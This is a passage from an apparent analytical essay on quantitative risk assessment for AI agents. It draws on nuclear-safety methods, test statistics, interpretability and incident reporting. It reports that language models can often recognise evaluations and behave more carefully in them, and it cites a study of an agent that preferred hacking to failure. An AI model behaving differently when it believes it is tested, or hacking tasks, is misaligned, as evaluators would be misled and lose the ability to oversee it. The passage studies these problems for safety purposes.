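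All these measurements assume that the agent behaves in a test as it does in real use. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading language models can often tell when they are being evaluated. Suppose an agent recognises 99% of tests and is always careful when it does. Of 3,000 tests without a failure, only 30 are then evidence of how it behaves in real use. By the 3/n rule, the analyst would claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 when the evidence only rules out rates above 1 in 10. Running more tests of the same kind is a very inefficient way to fix this, and it doesn't help at all if the agent recognises every test.

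A simulation could also overstate the risk, if an agent takes more liberties when it believes that nothing is at stake. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* compares runs in which Claude Opus 4 wrote that it was in a test with runs in which it took the task as real, but a model may recognise a test without saying so in writing. For driverless cars, the gap between simulator and road came from errors in the simulator, but with AI agents, even a perfect copy of the world could mislead if something else, such as an odd choice of tasks, revealed that it was a test.

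### What interpretability could supply

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, could help with test recognition by detecting an internal signal that the model takes a situation for a test. The signal would have to be very reliable. In the example, 2,970 of the 3,000 tests are worthless. A detector that finds 80% of them removes 2,376 and leaves 594 mixed with the 30 valid ones. The analyst would then have 624 clean tests and could claim a failure rate below 1 in 200, which is still far better than the evidence supports.

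Interpretability could also measure how close an agent is to a failure, which rare-event methods need, and show whether an agent and its reviewer make the same mistake for the same internal reason. Wisakanto and colleagues count inspection of a model's inner workings as a useful source of evidence. But they note that researchers have so far been unable to break networks down into components as engineers do with machines, so interpretability does not yet provide the failure rates for a fault tree. It will never provide the operational profile or the behaviour of users and institutions, because these are not inside the network.

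### Incident records

In 1982 the NRC could compare its risk estimates with 169 accident precursors. Jackson and colleagues find nothing comparable for AI. Reports in incident databases often lack detail about which tools or capabilities an AI system used, and it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed to an incident. The usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not record whether AI played a part. Estimates of the damage from the same incident vary widely between sources. Soon there will also be few cyberattacks without AI to use as a baseline.

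The example with two safeguards shows why reports from outside the company matter. Errors that the safeguards stop are a kind of precursor, but they look the same whether or not there is a shared cause. The company would learn of the five harms a day mainly through complaints from the people affected. Workshop participants pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets airline staff report problems without going to the regulator, and to legal protection for companies that disclose a risk before they have fixed it.

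Experiments can check parts of a model in the meantime. In an uplift study, researchers give some novices access to an AI system and measure how much better they do at a task than novices without it. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results with the experts' estimates for that step. Like the Halden experiments, which tested one part of a reactor assessment, this comparison would test the estimate of one factor but not the total.

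### The case against putting numbers on it

A sceptic can accept all of this and still conclude that nobody should calculate such risks yet. No one can check the estimates, which differ by a factor of ten between panels, and a regulator may give a precise-looking figure more weight than it deserves. Developers also have a commercial reason to prefer low estimates, and a model with dozens of uncertain inputs gives them many ways to produce one.

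A commenter on SaferAI's post objects that if experts agree on the narrow questions but disagree on the total, they must disagree about how to combine the answers. Asking only the narrow questions then hides that disagreement inside a model that the organisers chose. The commenter argues for asking experts directly how much damage they expect, because they can allow for things the model leaves out, such as defenders who improve after heavy losses. SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad question may be imagining different scenarios. They would like to check each method against the other, but have not had the time or money. They agree that the nuclear approach fits badly for loss of control over an AI system, and are working on a more qualitative approach for that risk.

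Their general defence is a comparison with the Reactor Safety Study. Although its numbers were disputed, the study made its assumptions explicit so that others could challenge them, led to numerical safety limits and drew attention to neglected kinds of accident. The comparison is fair for the first benefit but weaker for safety limits, because Rasmussen's team had failure records for pumps and valves, while SaferAI's estimates of what AI adds to the risk come almost entirely from opinion. Setting a limit also requires an upper bound on the risk, and the workshop's participants thought current models mostly give lower bounds.

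Wisakanto and colleagues add that if no one estimates the risk, someone still has to decide whether to release the system, only without writing down the reasons. They argue that for the largest catastrophes, the size of the harm matters more than a precise probability. That is true when deciding what to investigate, but not when deciding how much to spend on prevention, since a probability of 1 in 10,000 justifies spending a hundred times as much as 1 in a million.

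Rough numbers are most useful when large errors in them wouldn't change the decision. In the agent example, the 5% share of errors with a shared cause was a guess. If the true share is ten times smaller, there are 0.6 harms a day instead of 5.1, and the shared cause still accounts for more than 80% of them. The company should still look for that cause before it buys a better filter. This holds for any share above about 1 in 1,000.
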